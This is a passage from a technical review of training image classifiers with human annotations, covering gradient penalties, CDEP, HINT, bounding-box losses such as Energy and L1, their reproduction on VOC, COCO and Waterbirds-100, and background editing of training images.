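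They add it to the cross-entropy loss, along with a standard penalty on large weights. Images without annotations have *A* = 0 everywhere and contribute only to the cross-entropy loss, so people don't have to annotate every image.

The method shrinks gradients in irrelevant areas but does not try to enlarge those in relevant ones. Ross and colleagues explain that gradients for relevant pixels should often be small when an image is far from the boundary between categories, and that nobody knows in advance how large they ought to be. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the pixels marked as irrelevant, because human annotations can be imprecise and a penalty still lets the network use a marked pixel if it helps enough.

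The logarithm performed best in practice, and a two-category linear model suggests why. If a pixel has weight *w* and the model gives one category the probability *p*, the derivative of that probability is *p*(1 − *p*)*w*, while the derivative of the summed log-probabilities is (1 − 2*p*)*w*. At *p* = 0.99, the first is about 0.01*w* and the second is −0.98*w*. A penalty on the derivative of the probability would therefore almost vanish for images that the model classifies confidently, including those where its confidence comes from a shortcut.

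λ is harder to choose than most training settings. Developers usually pick the value with the best accuracy on held-out images, but if those images contain the same shortcut, this favours a λ too small to remove it. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ until the penalty and the cross-entropy loss are about the same size. In their tests, accuracy on shifted images was highest in that range, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference. They usually set λ to 1,000. When λ was far too large, the classification loss became negligible and the network did no better than guessing.

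In the Decoy MNIST test, the grey square in the corner measured 4 × 4 pixels. Its brightness in training was 255 − 25 × the digit, so a zero came with a white square and a nine with a nearly black one. The classifier was a fully connected network with hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. Marking the squares as irrelevant in training raised its test accuracy from 55% to 96%, the level it reached on ordinary digits. Rieger and colleagues repeated the test with a convolutional network, which reached 60.1% without a penalty and 99.0% with one.

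Decoy MNIST is an easy case because the square never overlaps the digit and the annotation covers the square exactly. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested gradient penalties in more varied conditions. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and made the label correlate with a coloured square, the type of background or a colour cast over the whole image. One penalty reduced attribution outside the garment, and another matched the attribution map to the garment's outline. The penalties raised the share of attribution on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy on images with random shortcuts rose by at most 1.6 points on average, even though the team chose λ using accuracy on such images, which developers often cannot do. The near-complete recovery on Decoy MNIST is therefore a poor guide to how well the penalty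 works on other shortcuts.

### Finding alternative models without annotations

Ross and colleagues also proposed a method, find-another-explanation, for cases where nobody knows which features are misleading. It starts with an ordinary network and marks the pixels in each training image whose gradient is at least a set fraction of the largest in that image. A fraction of 0.67 is often used, which selects about 2–5% of the pixels. The method then trains a new network with a penalty on the marked pixels, adds that network's most influential pixels to the marked set, and repeats until accuracy drops or the gradient maps stop changing. An expert can then compare the networks and choose the one that relies on the most sensible evidence.

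One test used images of 5 × 5 pixels in four colours, which either of two rules could classify perfectly. In one category, all four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other, neither was true. Ordinary training always produced a network that used the corners. The second network in the sequence used the top row. The third had noisy maps and low accuracy, as expected when no useful rule remained.

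On Decoy MNIST, the second network already matched the accuracy of a network trained on ordinary digits, without anyone marking the squares. Some later networks started using the squares again, so more rounds did not always help. The method also doesn't distinguish good evidence from shortcuts, so if the first network relies on the object, the second has to rely on something else.

With the same toy dataset, marking the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the training set, made the network rely on the top row instead. Fifty annotated images were enough when every training batch included some of them. Annotations also reduced the number of training images needed for 95% accuracy, from almost 10,000 to fewer than 100 when all pixels except the corners were marked as irrelevant.

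### GradMask and the difference between two categories

In medical images, a specialist's outline of a lesion can serve as the annotation, with everything outside it marked as irrelevant. Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, used such outlines to reduce overfitting in small medical datasets. The simpler version of their method penalises the gradient of the "unhealthy" output outside the lesion. The version they tested penalises the gradient of the difference between the two outputs:

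$$\left\| \frac{\partial\,|\hat{y}_1 - \hat{y}_0|}{\partial x} \cdot (1 - x_{\text{seg}}) \right\|_2$$

Here *ŷ*₁ and *ŷ*₀ are the outputs for "unhealthy" and "healthy", and *x*_seg is 1 inside the lesion and 0 outside it. Simpson and colleagues argue that only evidence that separates the categories can cause overfitting. A brighter background that raises both outputs equally cannot change the diagnosis. The simpler version would still penalise it, but the equal changes cancel when one output is subtracted from the other. In a two-category linear model, the gradient of this difference is the same at every probability, whereas the gradient that Ross and colleagues use falls to zero when *p* is 0.5.

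Simpson and colleagues trained networks on 64 or 128 images and averaged the results over 20 runs. AUC rose from 0.809 to 0.836 on liver scans, from 0.776 to 0.783 on pancreatic tumours and from 0.864 to 0.877 on heart scans. It fell from 0.826 to 0.798 on brain tumours. Each gain was smaller than the larger of the two standard deviations across runs, so the evidence for a benefit is weak.

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), a group that included all four GradMask researchers, later tested GradMask and the penalty by Ross and colleagues on a known shortcut. They generated images with one or two crosses and a corner box whose position indicated the number of crosses. In the test images, the position indicated the wrong number. An ordinary network relied on the box and had an AUC of 0. Both methods prevented this,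 but training was unstable and neither reached the best possible performance, even though each training image came with an exact outline of the crosses.

### Contextual decomposition and skin lesions

A gradient measures how the output would respond to a small change in the input, which can differ greatly from how much a feature contributed to the output. If the network's response to a coloured patch has levelled off, the gradient there is zero, so a gradient penalty misses the patch however much it contributed.

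Rieger and colleagues instead penalise the contribution of a whole group of pixels. They use contextual decomposition, a method that splits the score into a part β that comes from the chosen group and a part γ that contains everything else. For a weighted sum such as 3 × patch + 2 × lesion, β for the patch is simply 3 × patch. In a deep network, the method carries both parts through every layer, with a rule for dividing the output of each type of layer. β and γ always add up to the original score. The penalty, called CDEP for "contextual decomposition explanation penalization", is the absolute difference between β and a target set by the user:

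$$\lambda \sum_i \sum_S \left\| \beta(x_{i,S}) - \text{target}_{i,S} \right\|_1$$

where *i* stands for an image and *S* for a group of pixels in it. For an irrelevant patch, the target is zero. As Heo and colleagues note, this differs from other penalties because the annotation is an input to the attribution method. The software does not first compute a full map and then compare it with the mask.

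CDEP computes its decomposition during the forward pass, so training needs only one ordinary backward pass. This is particularly useful for a pretrained network whose early layers stay fixed, because training doesn't need gradients through those layers. Rieger and colleagues describe CDEP as often far faster and less memory-intensive than gradient penalties. On Decoy MNIST, however, where they trained the whole network, CDEP took 17.1 seconds per pass through the data and used 0.068 gigabytes of memory, both more than the squared-gradient penalty. They report that CDEP is more efficient than that penalty when the early layers are fixed.

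Their main test used 19,372 photographs of benign skin lesions and 2,282 of malignant ones, all from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). About half of the benign images show a colourful patch next to the lesion, and none of the malignant images do. A network can therefore learn that a patch means "benign". A program found the patches by dividing each photograph into segments and picking out those whose colour differed strongly from typical white skin, so no one had to mark them by hand.

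The researchers used a pretrained VGG16 network and trained only its final layers. They evaluated it with AUC and the F1 score, which combines the share of "malignant" predictions that are correct with the share of malignant lesions the network finds. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Training method | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
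|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, patch images left out | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Squared-gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP gave the best results, but leaving out the training images with patches achieved about half of its improvement on images without patches. The squared-gradient penalty may have done poorly partly because it needed so much memory that Rieger and colleagues had to use small batches and a low learning rate, and could not try many values of λ. The scores also cannot be used to estimate how often a patch would cause a network to miss a cancer, because no malignant lesion in the collection has a patch beside it.

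The lesion images contained another shortcut that the program did not mark. Doctors often place a ruler next to a lesion they believe to be cancerous. In a rough count, 13% of malignant images and 5% of benign ones showed some kind of measuring device. Both the ordinary network and the one trained with CDEP learned to use this cue. The penalty reduced reliance on the patches, but someone would have had to notice and mark the rulers for it to work on them too.

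CDEP can penalise any group of pixels, so it can penalise single pixels without penalising their combinations. Rieger and colleagues used this on coloured digits. In training, each digit had its own colour, and in the test images the colours were inverted. A single pixel carries colour but not shape, so they penalised the contributions of individual pixels. This raised test accuracy from 0.2% to 31.0%, which is well above the 10% expected from guessing but still low for an easy task. The squared-gradient penalty left accuracy at 0.2%.

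### Ranking regions by importance

The methods above need an annotation that separates relevant pixels from irrelevant ones, but human judgements of relevance are sometimes more gradual. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) addresses visual question answering, in which a model chooses an answer to a question about a photograph. Such models often rely on the wording of the question. For example, they may answer "yellow" when asked about the colour of bananas, even if the ones in the photograph are green.

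The researchers used maps from an earlier experiment in which people sharpened parts of a blurred photograph until they could answer the question. These maps covered about 6% of the dataset. The model divides each photograph into overlapping rectangular regions. If *E*_in is the average human attention inside a region and *E*_out the average outside it, the region's importance to people is

$$s = \frac{E_{\text{in}}}{E_{\text{in}} + E_{\text{out}}}$$

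so a region with 0.6 inside and 0.2 outside scores 0.75. The region's importance to the model is the sum of the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to the features that describe the region.

Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT) compares only the order of the human scores and the gradients. Comparing their values directly would make little sense, because the human scores lie between 0 and 1 while the gradients have no fixed range. HINT finds every pair of regions that the model ranks the opposite way from people and adds up the absolute differences between the model's scores for those pairs. Suppose three regions have human scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 and model scores of 1, 3 and 0.5. Only the first two are in the wrong order, so the loss is 3 − 1 = 2. If the model's score for the first region rises to 3.1, the loss is zero, although the second region still has almost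 as much influence. A ranking loss can therefore leave the model relying considerably on less relevant regions.

Many of these models already contain attention weights, which set how much of each region's features enters the later layers. Training those weights to match the human maps would take less computation. Selvaraju and colleagues tried this and found that it did not reduce reliance on the question, because the later layers could still produce an answer without using the features from the right region. HINT's gradients run from the answer back to the regions, so they include the later layers, but training on them requires, again, the gradient of a gradient.

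In the VQA-CP dataset, the most common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets. For example, "tennis" might be the most common answer to questions about sport in the training set, and "volleyball" in the test set. HINT raised test accuracy on VQA-CP by 7 percentage points, to 46.7%.

A year later, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan showed in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (2020) that the human maps were not responsible for this gain. In their own runs, HINT improved accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2%. Accuracy was 48.0% when they inverted the human scores, so that the least relevant regions counted as the most important, and 48.1% when they used random scores. All versions also lowered accuracy on the training set, from 84.0% to between 71% and 74%. They conclude that the extra loss disrupts what the model has learned about common answers,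 which helps when those answers change. Training with a simple penalty on all answers, right or wrong, gave 48.9% accuracy without any annotations.

The human scores did have some effect. HINT models trained with them relied on relevant regions more often than models trained with inverted or random scores, but only 30% of their correct answers depended most on one of the three regions that people considered most relevant. Inverted annotations are a useful control for any localisation loss. In the 5 × 5 images of Ross and colleagues, by contrast, the position of the marks clearly mattered, because penalising the corners made the network switch to the other rule.

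### Four losses for bounding boxes

Bounding boxes pose another problem because they include some background pixels. This matters if the loss requires attribution throughout the box, but not if it only discourages attribution outside. Rao and colleagues compared four losses on everyday photographs, three from earlier work and one of their own.

In the formulas below, *M* is 1 inside the box and 0 outside. *A*⁺ is the map with its negative values set to zero, and *Â*⁺ is *A*⁺ divided by its largest value, so its maximum is 1. *Â* is the map with its negative values kept, divided by its largest absolute value. The sums run over all *N* locations *i*.

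The **L1 loss** is the average absolute difference between the box and the map:

$$\mathcal{L}_{L1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left| M_i - \hat{A}^+_i \right|$$

The **per-pixel cross-entropy loss** includes only the locations inside the box:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPCE}} = -\frac{1}{\sum_i M_i}\sum_i M_i \log \hat{A}^+_i$$

The **RRR\* loss** extends the squared-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues to any attribution method and includes only the locations outside the box:

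$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RRR*}} = \sum_i (1 - M_i)\,\hat{A}_i^2$$

The **Energy loss** is the EPG score with a minus sign, so that lowering the loss raises the score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Energy}} = -\frac{\sum_i M_i A^+_i}{\sum_i A^+_i}$$

In a map of four cells with attributions of 4, 1, 2 and 1, where the first two cells lie in the box, the EPG score is (4 + 1)/8 = 0.625. The other losses use the attributions divided by the largest value, which are 1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The L1 loss is (0 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25)/4 = 0.375. The RRR* loss is 0.5² + 0.25² = 0.3125. The cross-entropy loss is −(ln 1 + ln 0.25)/2 ≈ 0.69.

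If the second cell's attribution moves to the first, the map becomes 5, 0, 2 and 1. The share inside the box has not changed, so EPG stays at 0.625, but L1 rises to 0.40 because the second cell is now empty. The table also includes a map with attribution spread evenly over the box and one with no attribution outside the box.

| Attributions (first two cells in the box) | EPG | L1 | Cross-entropy | RRR* |
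|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 2, 1 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.69 | 0.3125 |
| 5, 0, 2, 1 | 0.625 | 0.40 | infinite | 0.20 |
| 2.5, 2.5, 2, 1 | 0.625 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 4, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.1875 | 0.69 | 0 |

L1 and cross-entropy both force the model to use the whole box. If the box around a heron includes some of the pond, these losses fall when the map highlights that water as strongly as the bird. Cross-entropy is less suitable than L1 for removing shortcuts because it does not depend on attribution outside the box. It is zero for the third map, even though three-eighths of the attribution lies on the background, and it stays zero if that background attribution is removed.

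The Energy loss lets the model use any part of the box. For the first map, adding a small amount of attribution to either cell in the box raises EPG at a rate of 3/64, so the loss favours neither. Adding it to either cell outside lowers EPG at a rate of 5/64. The classification loss can then determine which part of the box is most useful. However, if the pond helps to predict the label, the Energy loss doesn't stop the model from using the water inside the box.

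RRR* also doesn't constrain attribution inside the box, but because it divides by the largest value, a high value there can lower the loss. The first three maps have the same attribution outside the box, 2 and 1, yet their losses range from 0.20 to 0.80. The loss is lowest when a single cell in the box has a very high value, so a model can reduce it by concentrating its evidence on one small part of the object, without relying any less on the background.

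The division does prevent the model from lowering the loss by shrinking every attribution. Halving them all leaves each of the four losses unchanged, whereas it would reduce an unnormalised squared penalty to a quarter without changing the model's relative reliance on object and background. Heo and colleagues observed that penalties on poorly normalised scores smooth the whole model for this reason.

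The losses also differ in how they treat negative attributions. Suppose the third cell has −2 instead of 2, meaning that this piece of background counts against the category. RRR* squares the value, so it stays at 0.3125. EPG improves from 0.625 to 0.83 and L1 from 0.375 to 0.25, because both treat the negative value as zero. A model trained with EPG or L1 can therefore use the background as evidence against a category without any penalty on that category's map.

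## What bounding-box guidance achieves on everyday photographs

The four-cell maps above show what each localisation loss rewards, but a deep network trained on real photographs may respond differently. In 2023, Rao and colleagues compared the losses on two large photograph collections and on a bird dataset with misleading backgrounds. Training with boxes moved attribution onto the marked objects in most of their networks. Accuracy usually fell a little on ordinary test images and rose on birds pictured against the wrong background, though the networks still mislabelled many of those birds.

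### Networks, layers and the choice of models to compare

The two collections were PASCAL VOC 2007, with 20 categories and about 2,500 training images, and the much larger MS COCO 2014, with 80 categories. One photograph can show a person, a bicycle and a dog, so the network predicts separately whether each category is present. Rao and colleagues measured classification mainly with the F1 score.

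The team guided three versions of ResNet-50: a standard one, using input times gradient and Grad-CAM maps; 𝒳-DNN, the special network for integrated gradients mentioned earlier; and a B-cos network, using its built-in maps. The losses ranked in the same order on B-cos versions of a DenseNet-121 and a small vision transformer. The team started every network from ImageNet pretraining, trained it normally on the new photographs, then continued for 50 passes through VOC or 10 through COCO with a localisation loss added.

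They computed the maps at the input, at the last convolutional layer and at three layers in between. For a deeper layer, the software treats that layer's output as the input image, computes a coarse map on it and enlarges the map to the photograph's size.

Guidance has two goals, good classification and good maps, so there is no single best model. A large λ may give excellent maps but poor classification, and a small λ the reverse. Rao and colleagues therefore trained each combination of network, layer and loss with three values of λ, and scored every saved version on F1, EPG and IoU. They kept the versions on the Pareto front, which are those for which no other version was at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one. For example, considering only F1 and EPG, suppose three versions score 80% and 60%, 78% and 70%, and 77% and 65%. The third drops out because the second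 is better on both scores. The first two stay, and the choice between them depends on what the user needs. If the front for one loss lies above the front for another along its whole length, the first loss is better at any balance between the two goals.

The illustrated attribution maps come from the version on each front with the highest EPG among those that lost at most 5 points of F1. They show guidance at nearly full strength, and a developer who could not accept that loss of F1 should expect less tidy maps.

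### Energy and L1 each win on their own measure

The Energy loss gave the best EPG scores for a given F1 on both collections, for all three network types and at both the input and the final layer. The L1 loss gave the best IoU with few exceptions. This is unsurprising, since each loss rewards much the same thing as the score it did best on.

Rao and colleagues made a more independent comparison of the Energy and L1 losses using pixel masks, which VOC provides for some test images and neither loss uses in training. They calculated how much of the attribution inside each box fell on the object itself, and Energy did better than L1 for every network and layer they tested. In the illustrations, Energy and RRR* highlight a fairly small part of a cat, whereas L1 spreads attribution over the whole box, including the background. The cross-entropy loss barely changed the maps.

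The type of network mattered as much as the loss. The table gives VOC results for networks guided at the input layer. The first two rows show the highest EPG that each network reached, though the B-cos network could go higher with a further loss of F1.

| Guided network | Attribution map | EPG | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | Input times gradient | 55.8% | 69.0% |
| 𝒳-DNN ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients | 62.3% | 68.9% |
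| B-cos ResNet-50 | Built-in | 71.7% | 79.4% |

B-cos networks also had the best maps before guidance, and they gained the most from it. For the other two network types, IoU at the input layer hardly improved. Rao and colleagues suspect that these networks' input-layer maps are too noisy to optimise well. At the final layer, the attribution methods differ little. Grad-CAM there is nearly the same calculation as input times gradient for the standard network, and all three network types improved on both EPG and IoU.

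### The cost in accuracy on matched images

Guidance sometimes improved classification as well. One 𝒳-DNN model gained 7.2 points of EPG and 1.4 points of F1 over the unguided network, and another gained 11.9 points of IoU with the same rise in F1. Some standard networks guided at the final layer also improved in both localization and classification. Part of these gains could come from the additional training, since the unguided network is the one from before that training.

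Better localisation more often came with lower F1. This is because people appear next to bicycles in the matched test set, just as they do in the training photographs. A network that counts a person as evidence for a bicycle will therefore be right more often, especially when the bicycle is small or half hidden. Guidance discourages the network from using the person, which makes the task harder, and no test image lowers the score of networks that still do so. As in the earlier example with one object feature and one background feature, a rule that ignores the background can score lower on matched images and still be the better one. A drop in F1 on a matched test set may therefore mean that guidance is working, but it may also mean that the penalty has made the network worse at using the object, and the matched score cannot distinguish the two.

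The trade-off does not always appear. In *Model Guidance via Explanations Turns Image Classifiers into Segmentation Models*, Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2024) trained attribution maps to outline objects in VOC 2012, using pixel masks and an ordinary segmentation loss, which penalizes wrong categories at each pixel. Their maps are equivalent to input times gradient. A ResNet-50's F1 score was 81.6% before this training and 80.8% after training with masks for 100 images, 82.2% with 500 and 81.5% with all 1,464. A VGG16's score rose slightly, from 81.3% to between 81.9% and 82.5% in the same three settings.

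Yu and colleagues suggest that their two losses mostly push the network in the same direction. Ignoring the network's constant terms, the values in a category's attribution map add up to its score. For a category absent from the photograph, the segmentation loss pushes the map down at every pixel, which lowers the score, as the classification loss requires. For a category that is present, it pushes the map up on the object and down elsewhere, so the score could move either way. Rao and colleagues, by contrast, guided only the maps of categories present in the image, one at a time, and the Energy loss depends on where attribution falls, not on its total. The two experiments also differ in their annotations and training data, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. Yu and colleagues tested only on VOC, so their unchanged F1 does not show how well their networks would classify shifted images.

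### Few boxes and loose boxes

Drawing boxes for a whole collection takes a lot of work, so Rao and colleagues repeated the B-cos experiment on VOC with boxes for only some of the images. With 25 annotated photographs, or 1% of the training set, the Energy loss raised EPG by up to 23.0 points, with a 0.3-point drop in F1. IoU improved by only 1.4 points, with a 2.5-point drop in F1. With boxes for 10% of the images, about 250, the results were close to those with all of them. They used much larger values of λ when boxes were scarce, a hundred times larger for the Energy loss, because the few annotated images would otherwise contribute almost nothing to the total loss.

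They also enlarged the training boxes by 10%, 25% and 50% to imitate careless annotation, and scored the resulting maps against the original boxes. Networks trained with Energy did about as well with the largest boxes as with the exact ones, while those trained with L1 got steadily worse as the boxes grew. This is because L1 pushes the map to cover the background that a larger box adds, and Energy does not. The standard and 𝒳-DNN networks showed the same pattern at the final layer.

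The experiment tests only one kind of mistake, enlarged boxes, which still contain the whole object. If an annotator leaves the dog's head outside the box or draws the box around the wrong animal, the Energy loss penalises evidence that the network should use. The experiment doesn't measure how much harm this would do.

They also tried to reduce computing time. The 1.7-fold speed-up mentioned earlier came from guiding the B-cos network at the second of the three intermediate layers. Guiding it at the third, closer to the output, made training up to twice as fast, and EPG at the input was still similar. At least with B-cos networks, a developer can thus get detailed input maps without running a full extra backward pass at every step.

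### Waterbirds-100

VOC and COCO cannot show whether guidance helps when a shortcut stops working, so Rao and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds-100, a stricter version of Waterbirds. In the training set, every landbird is on land and every waterbird is on water. In the test set, each kind of bird is equally likely to appear on either background. Remedies that give extra weight to rare groups cannot help here, because the training set contains no images of landbirds on water or waterbirds on land.

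Only the boxes indicate whether people want the network to use the bird or the background. Rao and colleagues supplied boxes for a random 1% of the training images, or about 48. They removed images of mismatched birds from the validation set used to choose when to stop training, since keeping them would have leaked information about the test. Guided results are averaged over four runs and unguided results over two.

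With the B-cos network, accuracy on waterbirds on land, which the paper calls the worst group, rose from 43.4% to 56.1% with Energy and to 51.1% with L1. Overall accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.2% with Energy and to 69.5% with L1.

The full results in the supplement are less favourable. Landbirds on water were harder for this network both before and after guidance, so worst-group accuracy in the usual sense rose only from 37.2% to 40.4% with Energy and was 37.0% with L1. The table shows the two groups missing from training.

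| Network | Guidance | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos | None | 37.2% | 43.4% | 68.7% |
| B-cos | Energy, input layer | 40.4% | 56.1% | 71.2% |
| B-cos | L1, input layer | 37.0% | 51.1% | 69.5% |
| B-cos | Energy, final layer | 41.0% | 53.1% | 71.1% |
| 𝒳-DNN | None | 39.8% | 38.6% | 69.1% |
| 𝒳-DNN | Energy, input layer | 47.0% | 49.2% | 73.1% |
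| 𝒳-DNN | Energy, final layer | 42.5% | 54.2% | 71.9% |
| Standard | None | 39.6% | 53.7% | 70.8% |
| Standard | Energy, input layer | 42.4% | 47.9% | 71.2% |
| Standard | Energy, final layer | 56.1% | 60.7% | 78.1% |
| Standard | L1, final layer | 57.1% | 55.4% | 77.8% |

The B-cos network guided with Energy still misclassified 44% of waterbirds on land and 60% of landbirds on water. Random guessing would get half of them right, so for landbirds on water, the background still determined the answer more often than the bird did. Even the best network in the table got about four in ten of these birds wrong. Every network scored above 96% on birds in their usual surroundings.

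The best network here was the standard ResNet-50 guided at its final layer, although B-cos networks had by far the best input maps on VOC. Guiding the same ResNet-50 at the input lowered its accuracy on waterbirds on land from 53.7% to 47.9%. The datasets differ, and some averages are uncertain by five to ten points, but the results give no reason to expect the network with the best EPG score to also be the most accurate under a shift.

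Rao and colleagues then reversed the task by asking the network to classify the background and marking everything outside the box as relevant. The two tasks have identical labels in the training images, so the unguided network is the same for both. Its accuracies on waterbirds on land confirm this, since 43.4% for the bird and 56.6% for the background add up to 100%. Energy guidance towards the background raised background accuracy to 62.8%, so the answer matched the bird in only 37.2% of cases, compared with 56.1% under guidance towards the bird. Moving the marked region changed the predictions in the intended direction, unlike in the visual question answering experiments above, where inverted annotations worked as well as correct ones.

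Several things could explain the limited effect. Training used about 48 boxes, and the team reported a single value of λ for this dataset. They chose the final version of the network by its accuracy on matched images, where a network that uses the background does just as well as one that uses the bird. Rao and colleagues also describe their guidance as "soft". The penalty discourages the network from using background evidence but doesn't prevent it.

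### An independent reproduction

Sauter, Miletić and two colleagues at the University of Amsterdam (2024) repeated part of this work for the 2023 ML Reproducibility Challenge. They retrained 18 of the 480 guided networks they counted in the original paper's main experiments on VOC and COCO. For this part, they used only COCO and ran each experiment once. They describe their results as indicative, not conclusive.

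| Claim by Rao and colleagues | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Energy gives the best balance of EPG and F1 | Held |
| L1 gives the best balance of IoU and F1 | Could not be checked |
| Energy keeps attribution on the object within the box | Held |
| B-cos networks have the best maps and gain the most | Held |
| Guidance at the final layer improves all networks | Held for Energy and L1, not for RRR* |
| Guidance can raise F1 in some networks | Held, but for different networks |
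| A few annotated images are enough | Held, less clearly |
| Energy tolerates enlarged boxes | Held |
| Guidance at deeper layers saves time | Not attempted |
| A few boxes improve accuracy on Waterbirds-100 | Held |

Sauter and colleagues could not check the IoU claim because the published code included neither the thresholds nor the images used to choose them. They left out the cross-entropy loss because it produced invalid numbers during training. They do not give a cause, but this loss becomes infinite when a location in the box has no attribution, as in the four-cell example.

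In the original experiments, F1 rose in some standard and 𝒳-DNN networks. In the reproduction, mostly the B-cos networks improved on both F1 and EPG. Both teams found a trade-off in most other cases. This disagreement makes it hard to predict which network will gain accuracy from boxes. Differences of about a point may well be due to chance when each network is trained only once.

The test with few annotations was also less demanding than the original. One percent of COCO's 73,872 training images is about 739 photographs with bounding boxes, compared with 25 for VOC. The evidence that 25 are enough still comes from the original experiment.

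The Waterbirds-100 code was missing, so the team wrote their own version from the description in the paper. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 40.5% to 55.0% with Energy and to 52.1% with L1, close to the original figures. In the reversed task Energy raised accuracy on this group from 59.5% to 63.1%, but L1 lowered it to 57.2%.

#### Box size and the EPG score

Sauter and colleagues also measured how strongly large objects inflate EPG scores on COCO. For a B-cos network, the correlation between box size and EPG was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Dividing each score by the square root of the box's area in pixels reduced the correlation to 0.17. Average EPG therefore depends heavily on the size of the objects in a collection, so scores from two collections are not directly comparable.

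They built the same correction into a new loss, Energy*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Energy*}} = 1 - \frac{\text{EPG}}{\sqrt{\text{box area}}}$$

On VOC it gave higher F1 and lower EPG than the ordinary Energy loss, but this may have little to do with fairness between large and small objects. If the area is in pixels, EPG for a 100 × 100 box is divided by 100, which makes the penalty a hundred times weaker at the same λ. Weaker guidance alone would be expected to raise F1 and lower EPG. Sauter and colleagues say that λ and the strength of the correction need further tuning.

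They also proposed a stricter measure, the share of all positive attribution that falls on the object's pixel mask. It equals EPG multiplied by the share of attribution in the box that lies on the object, so attribution outside the box or on background inside it lowers the score. On 100 COCO images with a single labelled category, their best guided B-cos network averaged 0.35 on EPG but only 0.16 on the stricter measure.

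#### When the surroundings are useful

Masks exclude the background that a box includes, and they are practical to draw if a small number is enough. But when Sauter and colleagues trained B-cos networks on VOC with annotations for 8% of the images, boxes gave better results than masks. The researchers suggest that the strip of surroundings inside a box may help the network, though a single run cannot establish this.

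To test whether people also need the surroundings, the researchers ran a survey with 110 responses, using six pictures that each showed either a real car or a toy car. Participants first judged a crop that showed little besides the car, then saw the whole picture. They changed their answer 99 times, and 80% of those changes were from wrong to right. The survey shows that the object alone can be too little to tell a real car from a toy, but it does not measure how often this happens in ordinary photographs, because the researchers chose pictures in which context seemed necessary. A network guided to ignore everything outside the box would lack the clues that helped these participants, such as the size of nearby objects.

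### Later uses of the Energy loss

Medical imaging researchers have since adapted the loss. *Attri-Net* (2024) describes a classifier whose attribution maps form part of the calculation behind each diagnosis. Its guidance loss is 1 minus the share of attribution inside the expert's box or mask, but it uses the absolute value of every attribution, whereas Rao and colleagues count only positive ones. For the earlier four-cell map with −2 on one background cell, absolute values give a share of 0.625 (5/8) instead of 0.83. Using the background as evidence against a disease therefore raises the loss on that disease's map. One dataset discussed in the paper, VinDr-CXR, has expert boxes for every chest X-ray, so the loss can apply throughout training.

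*Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) guides Grad-CAM maps with boxes around abnormalities. The method does not require the map to fill the box, since that would teach a network to spread its evidence over the healthy tissue around a lesion. Each abnormality has its own map and boxes, so a box around one abnormality does not count as relevant for another. The loss applies only when the abnormality is present and someone has drawn a box for it. As in the experiments by Rao and colleagues, the loss therefore does not constrain the map for an absent category, and a network could still use a hospital marking as evidence that a patient is healthy.

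*Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026) applies an Energy objective to an internal route that carries the evidence to the classifier, rather than to the attribution map, which is computed only afterwards. For comparison, it trains a second network with the same architecture, boxes and training recipe but applies the penalty to the map. The main experiments use bird photographs. In three exploratory tests on medical scans, the share of attribution inside the target rose each time, but thresholded overlap did not improve on the lumbar scans.

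## Using the annotation to alter the training images

Developers can use the annotation to edit the training images by removing, replacing or perturbing the pixels that people marked as irrelevant. If the shortcut no longer predicts the label in the edited images, relying on it no longer lowers the classification loss. A localisation loss, by contrast, leaves the images unchanged and penalises the attribution map.

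### Training on the object alone

The simplest edit is to erase everything outside the object's mask. In the earlier example with one object feature and one background feature, this makes "object only" the best available rule, which scored 84% on all three test sets.

After training, however, the network has to classify ordinary photographs, which have backgrounds. Suppose the software paints every background in the training images black, giving those pixels a value of zero. In the three-weight network described earlier, the background weight then multiplies zero in every training image. Changing this weight does not affect the loss, so training leaves it at its starting value. If that value is 2, the network will still use the background when it classifies ordinary photographs.

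Viviano and colleagues instead shuffle the pixels outside the mask, in a new order each time the network receives the image. This destroys any pattern in the background without adding a consistent artefact or changing the mix of pixel values. A shortcut based on that mix, such as the green of a meadow, would survive. On their pictures of crosses with a misleading corner box, a ResNet-18 trained only on shuffled images generalised to full test images, although its attribution maps still highlighted the box.

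Training can also use object-only images alongside the full ones. Dembinsky and colleagues compared the two families of methods in 2026. Training on foreground-only views raised accuracy on images with random shortcuts by up to 4.8 points on average, while penalties on the map raised it by at most 1.6.

### Replacing the background

Another option is to put each object on a background from a different photograph. *Noise or Signal* (2020) reports training a network on images whose backgrounds were unrelated to the object's category. On new images, this network was 17.3 points more accurate than an ordinary one when backgrounds were random, and 22.3 points more accurate when the background always came from one particular wrong category. On pictures of backgrounds without objects, it scored 15%, barely better than guessing. Replacement works best with an accurate mask, because an object cut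 out with a bounding box keeps a strip of its old background.

*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) uses replacement in an interactive procedure. The software shows a person an image with the network's prediction and an explanation of it. If the prediction is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the person marks the irrelevant part. The software then makes copies of the image, changes the marked part in each, and adds the copies to the training set with the original label.

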